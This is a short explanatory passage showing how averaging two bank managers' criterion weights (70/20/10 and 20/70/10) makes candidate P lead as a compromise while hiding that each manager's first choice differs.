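Averaging people's weights would hide such a disagreement. If one manager at the bank uses weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, and another uses 20%, 70% and 10%, their averages are 45%, 45% and 10%. P then leads with 80 points to Q's 78 and R's 74.5, though one manager's first choice is Q and the other's is R. Hiring P may be a sensible compromise, because both managers rank P a close second. But if the bank reports only the average, nobody will know that it was a compromise.
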